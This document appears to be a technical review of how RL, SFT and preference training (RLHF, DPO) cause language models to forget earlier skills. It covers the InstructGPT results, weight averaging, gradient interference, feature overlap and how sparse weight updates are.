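They trained three copies by RL for 98 steps each, with the same puzzles and no KL penalty. The first earned a reward for the correct conclusion, the second for using the required answer format even if the conclusion was wrong, and the third at random. A fourth copy learned by SFT from correct proofs, with about as many training sequences. All were then tested on new puzzles and on eight benchmarks in mathematics and science:

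| Training | New puzzles | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| RL, reward for correctness | 90.3 | 55.7 |
| RL, reward for format | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| RL, random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 |
| SFT on proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |

RL updates therefore don't necessarily damage reasoning in other subjects, nor do they improve it without a useful reward. But the random reward is a fairly weak test of harm because its advantages are unrelated to the answers. The updates tend to cancel out over time and may leave the model close to where it started.

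Formatting problems account for part of the drop after SFT. The model scored 9.2% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so many of its responses can't have contained a valid choice. The SFT learning rate was also ten times the RL rate.

The correctness reward lengthened the average answer from 1,700 tokens to 5,600, while the format reward shortened it to 900 and the random reward to 1,200. If long reasoning makes models ignore instructions, the model trained with the correctness reward, which improved most at mathematics, should also have become the worst at following instructions. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and science, so their results don't show whether it did. Running MathIF on the three RL models would be a simple test.

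A second comparison varied how much the reward penalised different mistakes. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, another vision-language model, to answer questions about images. Rewarding accuracy alone raised accuracy from 60.7% to 77.3%. But when ten people judged 100 false descriptions from each model, they spotted 60% of the trained model's errors, compared with 70% of the original's.

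The researchers then added a penalty for wrong answers that was larger when people found the claim hard to check. Accuracy rose to 79.0% and people spotted 77.2% of the errors. Scores on two general benchmarks barely changed under either reward.

The fall from 70% to 60% could have happened without the model getting worse at anything, because training may have removed the obvious errors first and left a higher share of subtle ones. In the question-answering test, the error rate fell from 47% to 19% on claims that people find easy to check and from 67% to 43% on hard ones, so hard claims made up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

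Pang and colleagues also had to change how GRPO computes advantages, keeping the subtraction of the mean but dropping the division by the standard deviation. With the division, rewards of 1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one give exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and −5, so a heavier penalty for certain questions may have no effect.

### When the measurement is at fault

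Some reported damage from RL reflects how a test scores answers. Phan and colleagues tested Vision-R1-7B, a published reasoning model, and it scored 0.0 on a set of multiple-choice questions about science diagrams, almost certainly because the scoring program didn't accept the form of its answers. The same problem can inflate gains. Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 6.2 to 64.9 on another multiple-choice science test after RL on mixed data, and much of that rise probably came from learning the expected format.

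Scores on small tests can be too high or too low by chance. On the AIME competition problems, Tu and colleagues found that the random seed and sampling settings alone could move a score by three to five points. They retested published RL models under the same conditions, averaging 32 attempts at each problem. Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9 on AIME 2024, compared with its reported 46.7. Other models came close to their reported scores, and a few exceeded them.

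Gains on mathematics tests can also come from remembered problems. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem, it still produced the correct final answer for 58% of the problems in MATH-500, but for none in the newer AIME 2025. Many experiments on forgetting start from Qwen models and measure the target gain with older mathematics tests. If that gain is partly recall, models trained with two different methods may reach the same score without having learned the same amount, and comparing their losses on other skills at that score can be misleading.

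## What did experiments on training from human feedback find?

Training a model on human preferences can make it worse at reading comprehension, translation and other skills, a loss known as the alignment tax. In early experiments at OpenAI, mixing pretraining text into the training repaired most of the damage, while a stronger KL penalty did not. Newer experiments have found losses ranging from almost nothing to about ten points on a single test.

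### A tax without any training

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for alignment taxes before they had trained any model by RL. They placed 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before each test question, without changing the models' weights. With these conversations, the smaller models solved fewer problems on two Python programming tests, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters solved more. On Lambada, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, the conversations lowered scores slightly, by an amount that did not depend much on model size.

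Askell and colleagues suspect that the long prompt confused the small models. The models can't have lost the ability to program, because the prompt didn't change their weights. A lower score after alignment training may likewise come partly from the model's new role as an assistant rather than from a lost ability.

### InstructGPT and pretraining text

The best-known measurements come from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from pretrained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They trained the models on demonstrations written by contractors (SFT), trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of answers, and then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors much preferred the resulting answers to GPT-3's, but PPO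 lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

To repair this, the researchers added pretraining text to the RL stage, a variant they called PPO-ptx. It maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

The reward $r$ pushes the model towards answers that the contractors would like. The term with $\beta$ is the usual KL penalty, with the tuned model as the first argument. It keeps the answers to customer prompts near those of the SFT model $\pi_0$ and makes errors in the reward model harder to exploit. The term with $\gamma$ protects the model's ability to predict ordinary pretraining text $z$. Plain PPO sets $\gamma$ to zero.

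These are some of the scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (conversation about a passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
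| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a statement follows) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

PPO lost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 in translation, and the pretraining text recovered all of the first loss and about three quarters of the second. RL usually does less damage than imitation, but this is a clear exception, since PPO scored well below SFT on the first four tests. However, PPO started from a different model than the one in the SFT column, with two epochs of SFT instead of 16 and with 10% pretraining data. Because this starting model was trained more lightly, the RL stage likely caused most of PPO's losses.

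The reward may explain the exception. Contractors labeled about 57% of the customer prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. The reading tests measure how many words an answer shares with a short reference, so a fuller reply that a customer would like can score badly. Answer format probably explains some of the remaining damage. PPO-ptx scored 15.2 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 27.5 without solved examples in the prompt, but the gap was only two points when the prompt included solved examples.

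Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a larger KL penalty could replace the pretraining text. They set $\gamma$ to zero in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply, whereas a $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored both scores with little loss of reward. The penalty in this sweep measured distance from GPT-3 itself. Measuring it from the SFT model gave similar results, so damage already done by SFT does not fully explain why the penalty failed.

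The pretraining text doubled the training time and preserved some unwanted behaviour. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 19% of the questions in a plain question-and-answer format. PPO raised this to 52%, but PPO-ptx only to 29%. The difference was much smaller in the largest model, where PPO scored 75% and PPO-ptx 69%. The protection also weakened when the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, with its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 falling from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

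### Do larger models pay less?

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF improved large models at most tasks. They trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models got considerably worse. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed about level when it did.

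Programming followed the same pattern. The researchers applied RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python, using conversations that contained hardly any code. HumanEval scores fell in the small models and rose in the large ones, so the skill could survive even when the reward didn't cover programming. The gain was modest, though, and prompting the original code model with a few examples worked slightly better than RLHF.

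Size can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT shows the opposite trend. Under plain PPO, the 175-billion-parameter model lost more than the two smaller ones on SQuADv2, DROP, HellaSwag and translation. On SQuADv2, for example, the losses were 10.8, 10.0 and 17.8 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

The choice of tests may account for part of the disagreement. Most of Bai and colleagues' benchmarks are multiple-choice, while InstructGPT's largest losses were on tests where the model has to write an exact answer or a translation. Bai and colleagues' large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, which also requires a written answer. Bai and colleagues suggest another possible cause. They collected their feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the text was familiar to the largest model and much less so to the small ones.

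They also found that during much of the training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)}$. Doubling the gain therefore took about four times as much drift from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. If damage grows with drift, the last improvements in reward will do the most damage for their size.

### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

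In the next large comparison, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for the most efficient way to avoid the tax. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model whose pretraining data is public. They first trained it on conversations and used the result, $\theta_0$, as their baseline, to separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. They then used rejection sampling to train it to be helpful and harmless. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

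As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common sense improved at first and then declined. The researchers tried these remedies:

- stopping the training early
- penalising changes to the weights
- training with LoRA
- penalising differences between the outputs of the old and new models
- keeping a moving average of the weights during training
- averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

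All of them reduced the tax at some cost in reward. Averaging had the best trade-off at nearly every setting, although it is also the simplest. It needs no further training and uses the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the new one). Lin and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and report that it reduces the tax without lowering the reward. By the formula, that would keep only a fifth of what RLHF changed, which is so surprising that $\alpha$ may stand for the old model's share in those experiments.

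Averaging also beat a KL penalty in PPO, though the researchers tried only three penalty strengths and found PPO unstable. Mixing in up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data worked better than averaging for reading comprehension, but worse for common sense and translation. They suggest that such a small sample of the pretraining data misses some skills. Four times their 400 million tokens of alignment data would be about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the full pretraining set (the paper gives lower figures).

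These comparisons provide limited evidence about RL because the researchers tested most of the remedies by training a model to imitate fixed answers. They collected the best answers from a finished run and trained the starting model again on those answers with the remedy added.

### Why layers differ

Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the old skills, while averaging the other blocks gave different trade-offs between them. Averaging the block nearest the input also improved both in models trained with PPO and DPO.

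Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features, meaning patterns in the input that help to predict the answer. In a simplified classifier, each model uses $n$ features, $n_o$ of which are common to both, and each feature misleads with probability $p$. If the tasks are similar, the accuracies are

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{single}} = F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big), \qquad \mathcal{A}_{\text{averaged}} = F_p\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)$$

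where $F_p$ is an increasing function. With no features in common, the quantity inside $F_p$ is 41% larger for the averaged model, because different features seldom mislead at once. With all features in common, averaging changes nothing. It also doesn't help if the tasks are unrelated, since features for one say nothing about the other. The lowest layers handle matters such as the meaning of words, which nearly every task needs, so a wider range of features there should help both conversation and translation. Higher layers serve more specialised purposes, and averaging them mostly trades one task against the other.

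The experiment on layers fits this account but doesn't test it directly, because the researchers did not measure which features either language model used. The good trade-off may have a simpler explanation. Close to a peak, performance falls with the square of the distance from it. If the old model is near its best on the old skills and the new one is near its best on reward, a model halfway between them would have a quarter of the damage and three quarters of the gain. This doesn't explain why the lowest layers gave an improvement in both, but RLHF may simply have made changes there that helped neither task. Zheng and colleagues' finding that freezing the lowest layers protected old answers is consistent with that.

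Because the blocks had different effects, a refinement of the method gives each block $k$ its own ratio $\alpha_k$. It fixes the mean of the ratios and chooses the values that make the RLHF model's own high-reward answers most probable. Three blocks worked better than six or nine, which apparently overfitted to the reward. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, the refinement raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are small, and averaging has since proved less reliable on other models. In CapTrack, for instance, merging protected old skills but lost some of the new legal skill.

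### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Preference training can still be costly for a modern instruction-tuned model. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training for helpfulness on Anthropic's public preference data, with either the full set or a random selection from it:

| Test | Original | Full data | Random selection |
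|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 |
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| Helpfulness | 61.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 |

The random selection achieved 84% of the gain in helpfulness with 39% of the average loss on the general tests. Most of the damage to mathematics and instruction following therefore came with very little additional helpfulness. HumanEval is the exception, but the two runs differ by less than four points on it, which may well be chance.

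The early finding that RLHF can damage other skills still holds, but a large loss is not inevitable. *RoadMapper* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-32B to plan solutions to research problems, and the model's score fell by 1.7 points on GSM8K and 0.6 points (three problems) on MATH-500. *LSC-DPO* (2026) tested a new variant of DPO on two model families and found no consistent loss relative to the SFT models it started from. GSM8K scores did not fall in either family, and the effect on other tests varied with the task and the family.

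The source of the preference pairs also seems to matter. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) found that online preference training did better overall than offline training on six benchmarks, including IFEval and GSM8K. This agrees with the evidence that training on a model's own current answers does less harm. Changing the pairs can reverse the result even when the objective stays the same. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO on randomly chosen mathematics pairs lowered MATH scores by about a point, while pairs built around errors selected by a checking model raised them by 1.5 to 1.9 points. Mathematics was the target of the training, so the drop is more a failure to learn than a case of forgetting.

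### Why a KL penalty can miss other prompts

A KL penalty is usually computed only on the training prompts, and a change that is tiny on those prompts may be large elsewhere. Suppose a model answers customers in full sentences 99% of the time, but on a reading test it gives full sentences and bare answers equally often. Training then raises the log-odds of full sentences by 1 on every prompt. On customer prompts, the rate rises to 99.6%, and KL(tuned ‖ original) is 0.003 nats. On the reading test, the rate rises to 73%, and the divergence is 0.11 nats, about forty times as large. The penalty includes only the divergence on customer prompts, and the reading score may fall badly.

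The order of the two models in the divergence adds to the problem. With the tuned model first, a model can stop giving a kind of answer that it used to give 20% of the time and raise the divergence by only 0.22 nats. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward gain of 0.005 would outweigh that penalty. Raising $\beta$ penalizes such changes more heavily, but it does the same to the changes needed to learn the new task, which fits the sharp fall in reward when Ouyang and colleagues raised it.

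The KL penalty applies only to prompts in the training set, and setting a limit on drift instead of a fixed penalty would not change that. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work on RLHF for language models chose a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to raise $\beta$ whenever the model drifted past it. Developers now usually fix $\beta$.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) revisits the InstructGPT comparison with mathematics as the target and automatic checks as the reward. It compares RL under three strengths of KL penalty with RL mixed with midtraining data, the selected text that developers use late in pretraining. The weaker penalties gave higher accuracy in programming, but the strongest gave the highest coverage, which presumably counts problems that the model solves in at least one of several attempts. A stronger penalty may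 thus preserve a wider range of solutions while making the typical answer worse, so the best setting depends on which of these a developer wants to protect. The penalty seems to matter little for mathematics itself. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it from GRPO changed the average score of a small Qwen model by only 0.6 points.

Another approach is to apply the KL penalty to the prompts that need protection. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learned mathematics by RL and then learned to chat. During the second stage, the penalty applied only to a store of 512 mathematics prompts, which left the model free to change how it chatted. One version, CoKL, left out any prompt that the mathematics model had failed in all eight attempts, since there was no correct answer to preserve. Moving the settings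 away from the chosen values tended either to limit learning of the new task or to increase forgetting. The method also requires developers to know in advance which skills are at risk, because a store of mathematics prompts does not directly protect other skills, such as translation.

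## How does one task interfere with another inside the network?

Learning a new task damages an old one when the two push shared weights in opposite directions, or when the new task moves weights that the old one is sensitive to. In one set of multiple-choice experiments, blocking the opposing part of each update prevented nearly all forgetting, which is good evidence that interference was the cause there. The evidence is much weaker that interference causes the damage to unrelated skills, or that it explains the gap between imitation and RL.

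### A single training step

The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradients of the two tasks' losses. A step of size $\eta$ on the new task changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, and the old task's loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}}^\top g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^\top H_{\text{old}}\, g_{\text{new}}$$

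The matrix $H_{\text{old}}$ holds the second derivatives of the old loss, which measure its curvature. Suppose both gradients have length 1, the step size is 0.1 and the curvature is 2 in every direction:

| Gradients | First term | Second term | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | −0.10 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Orthogonal | 0 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Opposed | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.11 |

With a step one tenth as long, the damage falls to about 0.01 for opposed gradients and to 0.0001 for orthogonal ones. But ten short steps in the same direction end at the same point as one long step, so the total damage is the same. This holds even for orthogonal gradients, because the old task's gradient changes after the first short step and is no longer orthogonal to the new task's. Smaller steps therefore help only if the model ends up with different weights.

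If the original model has already minimised the old loss, $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero and all the damage comes from curvature. A language model is rarely at the minimum for any one skill, so both terms can matter. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the update to each weight, so the actual weight change has to replace $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$ in the formula.

### When drift and damage go together

For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the drift on new prompts is approximately

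$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\right] \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F_{\text{new}}\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher matrix $F_{\text{new}}$ measures how sensitive the answers to new prompts are to parameter changes in each direction. At this level of approximation, the order of the two models doesn't matter. If $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero, the damage is $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top H_{\text{old}}\Delta\theta$, which has the same form with $H_{\text{old}}$ in place of $F_{\text{new}}$.

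Suppose a network has two weights, and $F_{\text{new}}$ gives them sensitivities of 4 and 1, while $H_{\text{old}}$ gives them 1 and 4. Moving the first weight by 0.1 produces a drift of 0.02 and damage of 0.005. Moving the second by 0.1 produces a drift of 0.005 and damage of 0.02, so the smaller drift comes with four times the damage. Drift reliably tracks damage only if the two matrices assign high sensitivity to similar directions.

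This may explain why the drift law works better within a task than between tasks. Different methods for learning the same task share both matrices, while a new task changes $F_{\text{new}}$. The law would then depend on how networks share weights and would not be mathematically necessary.

The approximation is a better guide to single steps than to whole training runs. In the experiment with digits and clothing, Shenfeld and colleagues scaled the weight changes by a Fisher matrix computed on the old task. The approximation implies that this measure should predict the damage at least as well as drift on new prompts does, but it did much worse. Either the weights had changed too much for an approximation that assumes small steps, or the calculation left out interactions between weights.

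### Blocking the conflicting part of the update

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested the first term of the expansion directly in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. They gave five Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks. They then trained each model on the questions it had got wrong and counted how many of the others it forgot.

Forgetting was concentrated where the gradients opposed each other. Among the old MMLU questions with a negative dot product, Qwen2.5-7B forgot 36.0% of the most negative third and 0.9% of the least negative third. In one case, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions, the two rates were nearly equal (12.6% and 11.1%). The dot product also depends on the length of the gradients, so the most negative third probably contains many questions that the model had barely got right.

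The dot product is a sum with one term for each weight. Yang and colleagues' method, CPL, freezes the weights whose terms are negative and trains the rest. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, in numbers of questions:

| Method | Learned | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 168 | 188 |
| EWC | 164 | 178 |
| A-GEM | 129 | 4 |
| CPL | 168 | 0 |

EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes to weights that matter for the old task. A-GEM removes the part of an update that points against the gradient for the old questions. Models trained with CPL forgot nothing in any of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and they learned at least as many new questions as with ordinary fine-tuning.

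A-GEM tests interference more cleanly than CPL, although CPL had the better result. CPL keeps only the terms that lower the old loss, so it also reinforces the old answers. A-GEM mainly removes the part of the update that would raise the old loss, and it kept 77% of the learning with 2% of the forgetting. The steps were very small, which presumably kept the curvature term small.

These results show that opposing updates caused most of the forgetting in this experiment, but not which weights store which knowledge. In the Qwen models, 47–58% of the weights were in conflict, about the share that random signs would produce, and which weights conflicted changed during training. None of the seven methods in the main comparison froze a random set of weights of the same size, which would have been a useful control.

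The old and new questions came from the same benchmark and had the same format. If a model chooses option B too often, training on its mistakes will make it choose B less, and it may then miss questions whose answer is B. Interference between mathematics and instruction following could work differently. CPL also needs the old questions to calculate their gradients. When given only some of them, it still reduced forgetting by 59–82% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, so the protection seems to extend beyond the stored questions.

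Another intervention changes the training signal and needs no old data. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting fell significantly when the SFT loss excluded tokens on which the model was confident but the training text disagreed. This may be because training on these tokens has to undo something the model already knows. But the tokens are also unfamiliar and tend to produce large gradients. Excluding them removes all three possible causes at once, so the result doesn't show which one causes the forgetting.

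### How correct answers can cause errors

Interference doesn't require wrong or contradictory training answers. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, analyse a simple model that forgets because it learns how its teacher words the answers. A prompt is a vector $x$, and the model replies with a single token. Each token has one of two meanings, and each meaning has $M$ wordings, as "4" and "four" are two wordings of one answer. Token $a$ has a weight vector $w_a$, and the model picks the token with the highest score, $w_a^\top x$. The weights split into two parts:

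$$w_a = \alpha_{m(a)} + \beta_a$$

Here $\alpha_{m(a)}$ is the average weight vector for the token's meaning, and $\beta_a$ is the preference for that wording. The preferences within each meaning add up to zero.

Suppose a prompt calls for meaning A, and the average score is 1 for A's two wordings and 0 for B's two wordings. If the model has no preference between wordings of the same meaning, it answers correctly. Training on another task then gives it a strong preference for one of B's wordings, so B's scores become 1.5 and −1.5 while both of A's stay at 1. The top token now has the wrong meaning, although neither average has changed. If the model sampled its answer instead of taking the top token, its chance of being right would fall from 73% to 54%.

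SFT creates such preferences because it copies the teacher's wording. Let $\rho(a)$ be the share of the teacher's answers with a given meaning that use wording $a$, and let $\mu$ be the new task's average prompt. Starting from no preference, the expected first step changes $\beta_a$ by

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho(a) - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mu$$

plus a component along the direction that separates the two meanings. The teacher's favourite wordings therefore gain score on any old prompt that resembles $\mu$, whichever meaning is right. If the teacher has a stronger favourite for one meaning than for the other, that meaning starts to win on prompts where it is wrong.

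An RL reward for correctness is the same for every wording of the right answer, so exact RL updates keep the wordings equally likely if they start that way. Liang and colleagues prove that when a model starts with perfect accuracy and no preferences, RL causes no errors on either task, while SFT causes some on both for a limited period. The proof requires a nonzero $\mu$ and a stronger preference for one meaning.

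They also simulated eight tasks in sequence. With updates averaged over 10,000 prompts, SFT caused forgetting at every learning rate and RL did not. This gap disappeared when the teacher's outputs did not favour particular wordings, or when $\mu$ was zero. With only 25 prompts per task, RL also produced errors, but fewer than SFT at every learning rate.

The errors in the proof are temporary, because long SFT training with small enough steps brings them back to zero. Instruction following and programming similarly recovered in Ren and colleagues' longer runs. The model may therefore help explain an early dip, but not a lasting loss.

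RL's perfect result also depends on the unrealistic assumption that the model starts with no preference among correct wordings. Real language models already prefer some wordings, and an RL update changes each correct token's score in proportion to its current probability, so common wordings become more likely relative to rare ones. The analysis covers a single layer with fixed representations and one-token answers, and Liang and colleagues did not test it in a language model. One test would be to rewrite the same correct solutions in an even mix of styles and check whether SFT does less damage.

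### Features that two tasks share

A feature is a pattern that a network detects, such as a colour or a grammatical form, and it usually corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity. Networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, measure how cleanly a layer stores feature $i$, with direction and strength $\phi_i$, by its capacity:

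$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^\top \phi_j)^2}$$

Two equally strong features at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If training rotates one until they are 60 degrees apart, both capacities fall to 0.8, and later layers can no longer separate the features perfectly. A feature that overlaps with others also loses capacity if it weakens.

A skill can suffer even if capacity stays the same, because later layers may still read the feature from its old direction. Realigning those layers would restore the skill, but it can't make up for lost capacity. This may be the physical difference between hidden skills, whose features have moved, and erased skills, which have lost capacity. It may also help explain why the overall change in activity predicted damage poorly, both in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment and in Huan and colleagues' models, since a total combines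 the two kinds of change.

In Masip and colleagues' simplified model, features that the new task never activates receive no gradient and stay unchanged, unless weight decay (a routine shrinking of the weights) makes them fade. The worst case is a feature that both tasks use but that supports opposite conclusions in each. Masip and colleagues tested these predictions in a small artificial network and applied the framework to one image model, so its relevance to language models is still uncertain. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) also describes it as an open question whether overlapping features are more prone to forgetting in general.

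In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B on a sequence of tasks, penalising changes in selected features instead of changes in weights. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

One explanation is that each weight serves many features. In experiments, protecting the weights important for one task constrained other tasks' features 91–96% as strongly as that task's own. Protecting features instead reduced this to 43–61%. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to important weights, a weak penalty still let the model lose about 10% of each task's score on average, while a penalty strong enough to prevent this loss severely impaired new learning.

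One version of the method stores 200 text sequences from each earlier task and keeps every feature unchanged on them. It reduced forgetting about as well as, or better than, an existing feature-based method that also stores old examples. But this version preserves the model's whole response to old text, so its success doesn't show that conflict over particular shared features caused the forgetting.

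The other version, which is closer to a test of interference, stores no old text and discourages changes in features that the new task doesn't use. It had the best average performance among methods that stored no old data and added no parameters for each task, but its lead over EWC was within the variation between runs for Gemma on one of the two benchmarks.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, looked for interference in the weight updates themselves. For each layer, they summarised a task's update $\Delta$ by the matrix $\Delta^\top\Delta$, which records the directions it uses and how strongly. For two such matrices $A$ and $B$, their measure of conflict is essentially

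$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}\big((A^{1/2} B A^{1/2})^{1/2}\big)}{\mathrm{tr}(A) + \mathrm{tr}(B)}$$

In one study of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the size of the update, 0.30 with the conflict between pairs of tasks, and 0.59 with the mismatch between task updates and the model's accumulated changes. The last correlation rose from 0.16 in the smallest model to 0.86 in the largest.

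This "conflict" measures how much the directions used by two updates differ, not whether their gradients oppose each other. An update and its exact reverse have the same $\Delta^\top\Delta$, so $\gamma$ is zero even though the second undoes the first. Two updates that use completely separate directions have a $\gamma$ of 1, although they may not interfere at all. Opposed gradients also turned up in different places, mostly in the matrices that determine which earlier tokens a model attends to. The accumulated mismatch and the forgetting may be correlated only because both grow as a model learns more tasks.

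### Attention heads before and after training

Rojas Nunez and colleagues compared the circuits inside their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training it on chemistry questions. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. The researchers considered only attention heads, which carry information between tokens.

To find the circuit, they used pairs of prompts with different correct answers, for example because the answer options had been swapped. They replaced each head's activity on the first prompt with a mixture:

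$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{first}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{second}}$$

They then adjusted the values $m_h$ to make the model give the second prompt's answer while replacing as few heads as possible. The heads that remained formed the circuit. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total.

After one epoch, the SFT model had kept 63.5% of the original circuit and the RL model 69.8%. After two epochs, the figures were 59.0% and 72.5%. Much of this overlap would occur by chance because the circuits are so large. The SFT model's circuit contained 46.0% of all heads and the RL model's 51.4%, so randomly chosen sets of those sizes would include about the same percentages of the original circuit. In another comparison in the paper, SFT kept 52%, which is close to chance, and RL kept 68%.

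The circuit was for answering chemistry questions, the task the models were being trained on. Learning that task should change the circuit to some extent, and such a change gives little evidence about circuits for programming or following instructions. The RL model's retention rose between the two epochs, so RL may have restored some heads that the earlier SFT stage had disrupted.

Neither SFT nor RL concentrated its changes in the most important attention heads. The correlation between a head's importance in the original model and the change in its role was −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL. The study is evidence that SFT and RL reorganise a network differently, but it leaves out the feed-forward layers and doesn't show that the reorganisation caused the forgetting.

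### Does RL leave most weights alone?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed that RL might preserve old skills by changing only a few weights, which would give it fewer opportunities to disturb them. In the published models they examined, RL and preference training had changed roughly 5–30% of the weights, while SFT had changed 85–94%. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

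They then trained the models again, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched or outperformed those trained with all weights free to change, and nearly all their weights ended up with the same values. The training data seemed to matter more than the objective. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and a limit on gradient size made almost no difference.

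The reply is that rounding hides most of the changes, and Shenfeld and colleagues' test of a more precise number format supports this. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains how. Models usually compute in bfloat16, which has so few digits that a weight's stored value changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, an Adam step is about 0.000003, so the weight would need some 26 steps in one direction to reach the threshold.

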